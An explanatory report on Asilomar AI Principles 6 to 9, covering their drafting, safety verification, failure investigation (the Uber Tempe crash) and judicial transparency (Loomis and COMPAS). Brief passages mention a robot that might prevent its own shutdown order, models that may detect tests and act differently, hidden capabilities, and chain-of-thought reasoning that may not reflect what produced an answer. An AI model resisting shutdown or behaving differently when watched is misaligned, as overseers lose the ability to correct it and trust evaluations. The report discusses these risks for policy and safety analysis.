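# Asilomar AI Principles 6 to 9: safety, failure transparency, judicial transparency and responsibility

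## The 2017 conference and the wording of Principles 6 to 9

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on them in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit organisation that ran the conference, publishes them as an open letter, and they are not binding. Principles 6 to 9 are the first four in the section headed "Ethics and Values". They concern the safety of AI systems, the ability to find out why a system caused harm, the explanation of decisions in court, and the moral responsibility of the people who make the systems.

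*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) has almost the same name as the 2017 principles, but it sets out the results of a different conference, held at the same site in April 2026.

### The conference and the drafting

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) contains FLI's programme and guest list. A two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants preceded the main conference, which ran from a reception on 5 January to lunchtime on 8 January. The organising committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who together wrote the standard AI textbook, and the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of FLI. The sponsors included Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project.

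Many of the guests ran or advised the leading laboratories, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. Philosophers and economists also attended, as did a smaller number of lawyers and campaigners, such as Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union. The Icelandic research institute IIIM, whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. FLI chose them, and its profile page *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its conferences as "invite-only".

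The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wrote the first draft. Its article *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. An earlier version, quoted by Rappler at the time, said they collected "scores of opinions". The organisers then looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a set of candidate principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily in response.

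At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the revised list. They proposed several new principles and better wordings for old ones, and sometimes offered competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle, and kept a principle only if at least 90% of participants supported it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, described the discussions in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He thought most of the candidate principles were "generic platitudes" and found it comic to watch eminent people debate them over lunch. Some participants rolled their eyes, others became emotionally invested, and Alexander heard that a few tables "did everything short of come to blows".

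The conference discouraged participants from reporting who said what, and FLI's account leaves out the rival versions and the votes on them. So outsiders cannot tell which wordings of Principles 6 to 9 were rejected, or how close the votes were.

### What the 90% figure measures

If 150 people took part and all answered the survey, 90% would be 135 people. FLI gives no response rate and no separate score for each principle, so the 90% figure shows only the minimum support each principle received.

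The threshold is also a minimum for each principle taken separately. Up to a tenth of the participants could have rejected Principle 6, a different tenth Principle 7, and so on, so the threshold guarantees only that at least 60% supported all four of Principles 6 to 9. It does not guarantee that anyone supported all 23, since every participant would have rejected at least one principle if a different tenth had rejected each of ten principles. The real overlap was probably much larger, because people who dislike one such principle tend to dislike others, but it cannot be calculated from the published number.

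FLI wrote that it wanted to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist", but it surveyed its own guests. They were not a random sample of AI researchers, still less of the public, so their answers are weak evidence of a shared vision. Alexander noted that the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, and that they realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. But Alexander also counted among them many prestigious researchers who had been publicly sceptical about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their agreement makes the result more interesting than a vote among FLI's supporters would have been.

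A high threshold also favours loose wording, because a sentence that people can read in several ways loses fewer votes. The organisers saw some merit in this. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI co-founder, told Gizmodo of Principle 1, on "beneficial intelligence", that "we hope people will interpret it in many ways". So the 90% agreed on the wording, but it is harder to tell whether they agreed on what Principles 6 to 9 require.

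### The text of the four principles

The official wording stands in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

- Principle 6, Safety, is that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". To this the drafters added "verifiably so where applicable and feasible".
- Principle 7, which has the title Failure Transparency, is a single sentence: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why."
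- Principle 8, Judicial Transparency, applies to "any involvement by an autonomous system in judicial decision-making". Such involvement should come with "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority".
- Principle 9, Responsibility, is about the "designers and builders of advanced AI systems". The drafters call these people "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions" (the use, misuse and actions of the systems, that is). They have "a responsibility and opportunity to shape those implications".

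The drafters defined none of the following terms, so this report defines them here. A system's operational lifetime is the whole period in which it is in use, including any learning or updates after release. Verification means producing evidence, by proof, testing or inspection, that a system meets a stated requirement. People dispute how strict a standard "verifiably" sets and how far "where applicable and feasible" weakens it. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasons for an output are hidden from them, either because they cannot read those reasons from the system or because its owner keeps them secret. An audit is an examination of a system or its explanation by someone able to check it independently.

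Alexander reported that one theme "kept coming up" at the conference: most modern machine-learning systems cannot give reasons for their choices, and people struggle to recover the reasons from the numerical weights inside. Alexander gave the example of a future prisoner who asks why the parole board refused release and learns that nobody knows, and that nobody could find out even in principle. Alexander thought this would be hard to accept even if the system predicted reoffending better than any human. The example falls under Principle 8, and would also fall under Principle 7 if the refusal was a mistake that harmed the prisoner.

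The four principles do not all cover the same systems. Principle 6 covers all "AI systems". Principle 7 is as broad, but applies only once a system has caused harm. Principle 8 refers to "an autonomous system" and Principle 9 to "advanced AI systems". These differences matter for a simple statistical program that scores defendants for risk and passes the score to a judge. If the program counts as AI, Principles 6 and 7 apply to it. Principle 8 may not, because a program that only advises a judge is arguably not autonomous, although the words "any involvement" suggest a broader reading. Principle 9 probably does not, because the program is too simple to count as advanced. Yet this is one of the clearest cases in which a person might want an explanation and someone to hold responsible. Critics have charged that Principles 7 and 8 are too narrow, and the terms used for the systems are part of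 the problem.

The principles also differ in whom they burden. Principle 6 sets a standard for systems. A system cannot owe a duty in the ordinary sense, so some person has to keep it safe, but the principle does not specify who. Under Principle 7, it "should be possible" to find the cause of harm, but the wording does not specify who must make it possible or who is entitled to the answer. Principle 8 mentions a person, the "competent human authority", who checks the explanation but does not have to supply it. Only Principle 9 places responsibility on a named group, and who counts as a builder is open to argument.

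Principle 9 is also the only one of the four without the word "should". It describes designers and builders as stakeholders who have a responsibility, while the other three are recommendations. Principles 6 to 8 use "should", although the drafters chose firmer wording elsewhere in the list. Principle 13, on personal data and liberty, has "must not", and Principles 21 and 22, on catastrophic risks and self-improving systems, have "must". These differences are only weak evidence of how firmly the drafters meant each principle, because many people edited the list in a few days. The drafters did not name anyone to enforce any of the four.

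A second version of Principle 9 appears in *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), a conversation with the philosopher about the principles, published by FLI in April 2017. In this version, designers and builders have "the obligation and responsibility to shape those implications", where the official text has "a responsibility and opportunity". "Obligation" is more demanding, because people can decline an opportunity without doing wrong.

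Neither the interview nor FLI's account of the drafting explains the difference. Conn may have worked from an earlier draft or from one of the rival versions. The interview's text of Principle 23 also differs from the official one, by an extra "for", which is consistent with this guess but doesn't prove it. Rappler had already printed the softer wording in early 2017, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) used nearly the same phrase about people in AI more than two months before the interview appeared, so the softer wording was not a later retreat.

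### Signatures, California and legal force

FLI's page for the open letter is dated 11 August 2017, but the principles were public by the end of January. On 31 January, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that more than 1,500 people had already signed.

FLI's page now shows 5,720 signatures. California legislators cited the same total in June 2023, so it seems that by then either people had stopped signing or FLI had stopped counting. Of those signatories, 1,797, fewer than a third, were AI and robotics researchers. Each signature covers all 23 principles, so it is weak evidence of what the signatory thought of any one of them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and then told FLI that Principle 19, on the limits of future AI, "bothers me".

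California's legislature took up the principles twice, and only the first attempt succeeded. In April 2018, Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced a concurrent resolution, which is a joint statement by the two chambers. According to the California Legislature's record, *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly adopted it on 25 June and the Senate adopted it on 30 August, by 39 votes to none. It was filed with the Secretary of State on 7 September. In the final text, *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The resolution creates no duty for any developer, court or agency, and its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author.

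A near-copy, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), followed five years later. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023, and on 23 August the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee, where it died. A second record of *ACR 96* (2023) also shows no Senate vote. The entry *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, but both legislative histories contradict this. Adoption would have changed little because the resolution, like its predecessor, only expressed support. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), an analysis for legislators, the sponsor acknowledged that the principles are "not legally binding".

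In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) celebrated California's 2018 vote as historic but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". FLI had called them "aspirational goals" in its February 2017 newsletter. Schneider had no objection to the principles as written, but told Conn, "I just haven't the slightest idea about how you would go about implementing these."

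Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, told Gizmodo that the principles were still worth having because norms shape behaviour even without legal penalties. Lin pointed out that the United States had not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines but had complied with it "so far" because a breach would be politically damaging. The comparison holds only where others can see a breach and impose consequences for it. Gizmodo worried that a company might earn so much from its AI that it could ignore condemnation. The principles have no provision for that case, or for revising the list.

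## Safety throughout a system's operational lifetime, and what "verifiably" means

None of the people FLI interviewed about Principle 6 objected to its aim. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called it "kind of a no-brainer" in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017) and said that nobody argues for AI that is safe for only part of its lifetime. The interviewees had more to say about what "safe" includes, what counts as verifying it, and whether "where applicable and feasible" leaves the principle with any force.

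### "Safe and secure"

Engineers usually call a system safe if it does not cause harm by accident, and secure if it withstands people trying to make it go wrong. A system can have one property without the other. A self-driving car may go years without hitting anyone and still be easy for a thief to take over remotely, while a medical program may be very hard to hack and still recommend the wrong dose.

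It is less clear whether the phrase covers bad goals. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin argued that matching an AI system to whatever values someone specifies is "not good enough", because some people's values are bad, and concluded that safety also involves policy and social norms. Suppose a government uses face-recognition software to pick out its critics for arrest. If the software makes no mistakes and no outsider can tamper with it, an engineer could call it safe and secure, yet it endangers everyone it identifies. Principle 10 deals with goals separately, which supports a narrower reading of "safe", but it is about aligning "highly autonomous" systems with human values. This software may not be highly autonomous, and Principle 10 does not settle whose values count. It seems simpler to read "safe" as safe for the people a system affects, not only for its owner.

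In Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), John Havens, who ran an AI ethics programme at the engineering association IEEE, asked for extra words to explain "safe and secure", such as "physically safe" and providing "increased wellbeing". His examples were a car that collects data on its passengers' faces and eye movements, and a virtual-reality headset that shows people depressing posts. A crash test would miss these harms. But a duty to increase wellbeing is much larger than a duty not to cause harm, and it is harder to check. Havens suggested existing measures such as the Better Life Index, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses to compare living conditions. Such an index can show whether people in a country are doing better or worse, but rarely whether one product was the reason.

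Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google Brain, hoped to get from security to safety more directly. Conn (2017) quoted his argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, FLI's article on this principle. He argued that if developers can stop even a malicious attacker from making a system take an undesirable action, the system is even less likely to take that action unprompted. The reasoning is that an attacker searches for the worst possible input, so if that input does no damage, ordinary users' inputs should not either.

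This works only if the attacker could have supplied every input that might come up in ordinary use. Researchers often test image-recognition systems against attackers who can make only small changes to a picture. A system can pass such a test and still fail on an unusual scene that nobody tampered with. Conn's article gives the example of a fatal crash in which a Tesla mistook a white truck for a clear sky.

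Goodfellow's argument also needs a complete list of undesirable actions. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017) why such lists tend to have gaps. Developers might require a robot to obey every order to turn off, but a sufficiently intelligent robot might prevent them from giving the order. Testers who look only for disobeyed orders would miss this. So resistance to attack is good evidence that a system will avoid actions its developers thought to forbid, such as revealing a password, but weak evidence that it will avoid other undesirable actions.

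### Three readings of "verifiably"

People have taken "verifiably" to mean proof, statistical testing, or certification against a checklist. Greene said that if the word means "mathematically, logically proven", "that might be impossible", but that a statistical standard, under which developers take steps to make a good outcome likely, may be too weak where there is a small risk of catastrophe.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every input within those assumptions. Dragan doubted that the traditional methods would scale to complex or learned behaviour. A proof about ordinary software can follow the steps a programmer wrote. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has written down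 what they collectively do. The specification is also hard to write, because nobody can define "pedestrian" precisely in terms of the pixels in a camera image. Dragan added that as AI advances, it becomes less clear what the constraints should be and easier to forget important ones.

For ordinary software, the scaling problem has since become much smaller. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many varied inputs to find crashes, and restated each test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, which Anthropic contrasts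 with the 20 person-years needed for the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel.

It does not matter much that an AI model wrote the proofs. As Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. People still need to trust the specification and the checker, which is a small program.

The specification in this case was narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other processors, which run different compiled code. A library could also satisfy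 the property while giving a wrong answer. Claude had to patch bugs in some libraries and could not prove some other targets at all.

These are proofs by an AI system about ordinary software. They are useful for Principle 6 because AI systems run on such software, and an attacker can exploit a memory error in it. But nobody has a comparable proof that Claude itself will behave well. Dragan's point about forgotten constraints also applies to the libraries.

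**Statistical testing.** Suppose that a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails in fewer than one use in a million. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer needs enough trials for this chance to fall to 5% when *p* is one in a million:

(1 − 0.000001)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999 ≈ 3.0 million.

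So the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials to reach the same conclusion. This is feasible for software that can run many tests at once, but much harder for a car or a surgical robot.

The result is also less reassuring for a system that will be used many times. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In ten million uses, a failure is almost certain. That may be tolerable if a failure means a badly translated sentence. If it could mean a catastrophe, the developer might want no more than a 1% chance of any failure in a billion uses, which implies a rate of about one in 100 billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure, or more than 9,000 years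 at one trial a second. Greene's worry about small risks of catastrophe is therefore well founded, at least where tests are the only evidence.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 3,000 scenarios and rewords each a thousand times, the 3 million results may support a claim closer to one in a thousand than one in a million. The calculation also doesn't apply to attackers, because they do not choose inputs at random. If one input in a billion makes the system reveal a password, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Statistical testing of ordinary use can therefore support the claim that a system is "safe" while providing almost no evidence that it is "secure".

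One reading of "verifiably" is certification against a checklist. Havens, who called "and verifiably so" a favourite part of the sentence, had this reading in mind. Even if two people disagree about what "safe and secure" means, one can show the other a certificate or a checklist, and the other can reply, "I see you got things 1-10, but what about 11-15?" A checklist lets an outsider see what a developer has done and object to what is missing, without understanding the inside of the system. But a system can meet every item on the checklist and still be dangerous. Havens also acknowledged, when discussing another principle, that people will try to cut corners if they regard safety standards as onerous checklists.

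The three methods work best together. A checklist can require a proof for the software that handles passwords and a stated number of tests for the learned part. Both the proof and the tests depend on being able to examine the system. Susan Craw, a computer scientist in Aberdeen, suggested in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview* that "verifiably so" might become possible if systems' workings were more transparent.

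### "Throughout their operational lifetime"

Havens thought the phrase "throughout their operational lifetime" was more important than "safe and secure". It rules out the simplest way to comply, which is to test a system once before release.

An update undermines the test result because the 3 million trials were run on the old version. Even a small update can matter, since a little extra training can alter a neural network's behaviour in areas unrelated to the purpose of that training. A developer who updates a system every week and wants the same confidence each time needs either 3 million new trials a week or a good reason to carry over the old results. If the system keeps learning while in use, there may be no stable version to test.

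The result can also stop being valid when the software has not changed. A medical chatbot might never fail in English but fail once in every thousand questions in Portuguese. If one test question in 10,000 is in Portuguese, the overall failure rate is one in 10 million, well below the limit, and the chatbot has about a 74% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. If the company then launches it in Brazil and a tenth of all questions are in Portuguese, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

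Susan Schneider described an extreme case of the problem to Conn, in which a superintelligent machine could "constantly rewrite its own code", so that people might not understand the program even at the start. Anyone who verified such a machine would soon know little about it, because its code would have changed.

Safeguards can also lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own assessment of its models, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter), which affected the company's rating of chemical and biological risk. Catching such a gap requires checking the filter throughout its use, because a certificate issued on the first day would not reveal it.

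### Verifying a frontier model in 2026

The document behind that commentary, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is a good example of what verification currently means for the most capable AI systems. To assess the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, Anthropic relies on a chain of verbal claims rather than a proof or a measured failure rate. It claims, for instance, that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely", and that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists weaknesses in the argument. Models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even 300 billion clean trials would be little evidence of how it behaves in real use.

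Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

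METR's agreement is therefore a judgment about July 2026, and its main support will weaken as models improve. The review was also "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much more access to Anthropic's data and covered a different danger, the automation of AI research. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with better access, they still had to rely on judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that this is a general problem,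 because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra thought it hard to confidently bound the risk even over a period of months.

### "Where applicable and feasible"

Havens would have deleted "where applicable and feasible" from Principle 6, saying that the words "kind of destroy the sentence" because anyone who dislikes a requirement can say that it does not apply or is too difficult. Havens's examples included an underwater system whose owner says that it is too hard to reach.

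The objection partly misreads the principle. Havens paraphrased the text as "safe and secure where applicable and feasible", but in the official wording the qualifier applies only to "verifiably so". The underwater system still has to be safe, and its owner is excused from showing that it is only if inspection is infeasible. Havens was right about the practical danger, though, because an owner who does not have to show that a system is safe can neglect safety for a long time before anyone finds out.

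Greene defended this kind of looseness, arguing that good principles are open to interpretation and "signal two or more things that need to be balanced". On this view, Principle 6 requires developers to make their systems safe, while allowing that "you may never be able to say never". This fairly explains why the drafters could not simply demand verification, since no system with learned behaviour would comply if "verifiably" meant proof. But the principle does not specify how to strike the balance, including how much a developer should spend before calling a test infeasible, or who decides (a question for Principle 9).

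Havens did not mention that the qualifier makes the duty depend on what is feasible at the time. Formal proofs were feasible for few software projects in 2017, and the work on the 123 libraries suggests that they are now feasible for many more. The principle now requires more of those projects. It may require less of the most capable models, because verification is least feasible for the systems that are hardest to understand. Those may also be the systems that could do the most damage. Principle 6 does not say, as a stricter principle would have, that people should not use a system for dangerous tasks if they cannot verify it.

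### How the EU AI Act treats a system's lifetime

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, shows what "throughout their operational lifetime" could require. The duties below apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that serve as safety components in certain products. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

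| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management process through the system's whole lifecycle, covering intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it up throughout the lifecycle |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that it still complies |

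Article 15 covers accidents and attacks separately, much as "safe and secure" does. It also covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs could feed back into their later inputs. Article 9 allows some risk to remain if the provider judges it acceptable, so the Act, like Greene, does not require a guarantee that a system will never cause harm. The Act is more definite about updates than the principle is. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies, unless the system is one that keeps learning and the provider planned and documented the change at the first assessment. In the Brazilian example, Article 72 would oblige the company to gather the data that could reveal the rise in failures.

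The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. On that timetable, no provider owes the duties in Articles 9, 15 and 72 yet. Under the Act's transitional rules, most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An unaltered system could therefore stay in use for years without being subject to these duties, even if the people and conditions around it have changed.

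## Explaining harm and explaining court decisions

Principles 7 and 8 both concern explanation. Principle 7 applies only after a harm, when it requires that people can find the cause. Principle 8 requires an auditable explanation whenever an autonomous system is involved in a judicial decision, whether or not it causes harm. A court could therefore violate Principle 8 by using a program that made only correct recommendations but gave no auditable explanation for them.

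The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published little on Principles 7 and 8. Judging by the titles, no article listed in FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* is about either one, although an FLI podcast with the lawyer Matt Scherer and the philosopher Ryan Jenkins covered the transparency of autonomous systems. Some researchers raised transparency when FLI interviewed them about other principles. In FLI's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld wished that the conference had spent more time on explainable machine learning. Susan Craw told FLI that people should be able to inspect why a system made a particular recommendation.

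### Principle 7: what counts as knowing why

People who ask why an AI system caused harm may want to know what went wrong technically, what change would have prevented the harm, or which decisions in an organisation allowed it to happen. An investigator may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

All of them came up after a death in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its report 20 months later. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected the woman 5.6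 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Its log then contained these entries:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately not moving and along the next lane |
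| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

These entries contain the technical explanation. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. So it treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and to brake hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. By then, hard braking could not do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

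The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software did what Uber had designed it to do, so an investigator looking only for a malfunction would have found none.

Several changes might have prevented the death. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran trials with a real car and a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings, the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing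 factors. Someone else could accept the same facts and rank these causes differently, and Principle 7 gives no guidance on how to rank them.

The organisational explanation starts months before the crash. Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible, partly because the radars used the same frequencies. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but it had not designed the software to account for jaywalking. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

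The investigators could establish all this because the car had recorded so much and Uber handed over the data. The records also corrected a witness. The operator said that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no such activity, and records from a streaming service indicated that her phone had been playing a video throughout the trip. Principle 7 therefore implies a duty that begins before any harm occurs, which is to keep records from which someone could work out the cause. The drafters did not mention this duty. (Whether anyone deserves blame once the cause is known is a matter for Principle 9. The NTSB does not assign it.)

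A large language model is harder to investigate. Uber's log contained intermediate conclusions in terms its engineers had chosen, such as "bicycle". If a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, a log of the conversation will contain the wrong answer but perhaps nothing about how it arose. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this can leave out what produced the answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading this reasoning as they become more intelligent.

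Even so, if the company has kept the exact version of the model, an investigator can change one detail of the patient's question at a time and see when the answer becomes safe. The investigator can also find out whether the company ever tested the chatbot on doses. So the investigator may be able to learn what would have prevented the harm, and who failed to prevent it, without learning what happened inside the model. But a reading of Principle 7 that accepted this in every case would be weak, because a company that doesn't know what happened inside can't be confident that its fix will protect the next patient.

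The European Union has changed who is at a disadvantage when the cause of harm is too hard to prove. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Suppose the software in an insulin pump delivers an overdose. If the patient has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, though the court can protect the manufacturer's trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective.

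The experts may be unable to explain the overdose even if the manufacturer discloses everything. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove them. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The patient can thus receive compensation without anyone learning why the pump failed, which leaves the problem behind Principle 7 unsolved. The directive gives manufacturers some reason to keep good records, since they may need them to rebut a presumption, but a manufacturer that never made a record has nothing to disclose. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could matter for systems nobody fully understands. The directive covers only death, injury, damaged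 property and lost data, so a person who spent an extra year in prison because of a bad risk score could not use it to claim for that year.

### Principle 8: the Loomis case

The best-known test of Principle 8's wording is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, before the principle existed. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

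The same report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge cited them anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence largely because the scores had not been decisive. The judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without them. Principle 8 is stricter because it covers "any involvement", however small. This makes it easier to enforce than a rule that relies on judges' own accounts of how far a score influenced them, which they cannot easily tell. Northpointe could still have argued that the principle did not apply to COMPAS because it was not "autonomous".

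Under Principle 8, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide a "satisfactory explanation." David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it mattered that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record used to produce his scores. Checking them would help a defendant whose file listed an arrest that never happened, but not one whose arrests the program weighted too heavily.

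Weld told the Future of Life Institute that every explanation rests on simplifying assumptions and that different audiences want different levels of detail. A defendant may want to know which facts to dispute, while a statistician would need the formula. SCL's *Negating Schrodinger’s Justice through AI Transparency* reported that a House of Lords committee in Britain thought it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation". If Weld is right, a full explanation may not satisfy a defendant, because the defendant would be unable to follow it.

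Principle 8 requires that an explanation be "auditable." Northpointe chose to keep the COMPAS formula a trade secret, so examining it would have required access but no new science. A court could have appointed an expert to examine the formula in confidence, which would arguably have satisfied the principle without making anything public.

Outsiders can also audit a program's results. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. These findings can both be true if the groups reoffend at different overall rates, so someone must still decide which kind of fairness a court needs, even after a good audit. In Conn's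 *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called the program discriminatory and cited it as proof that AI systems with the wrong values were already a problem.

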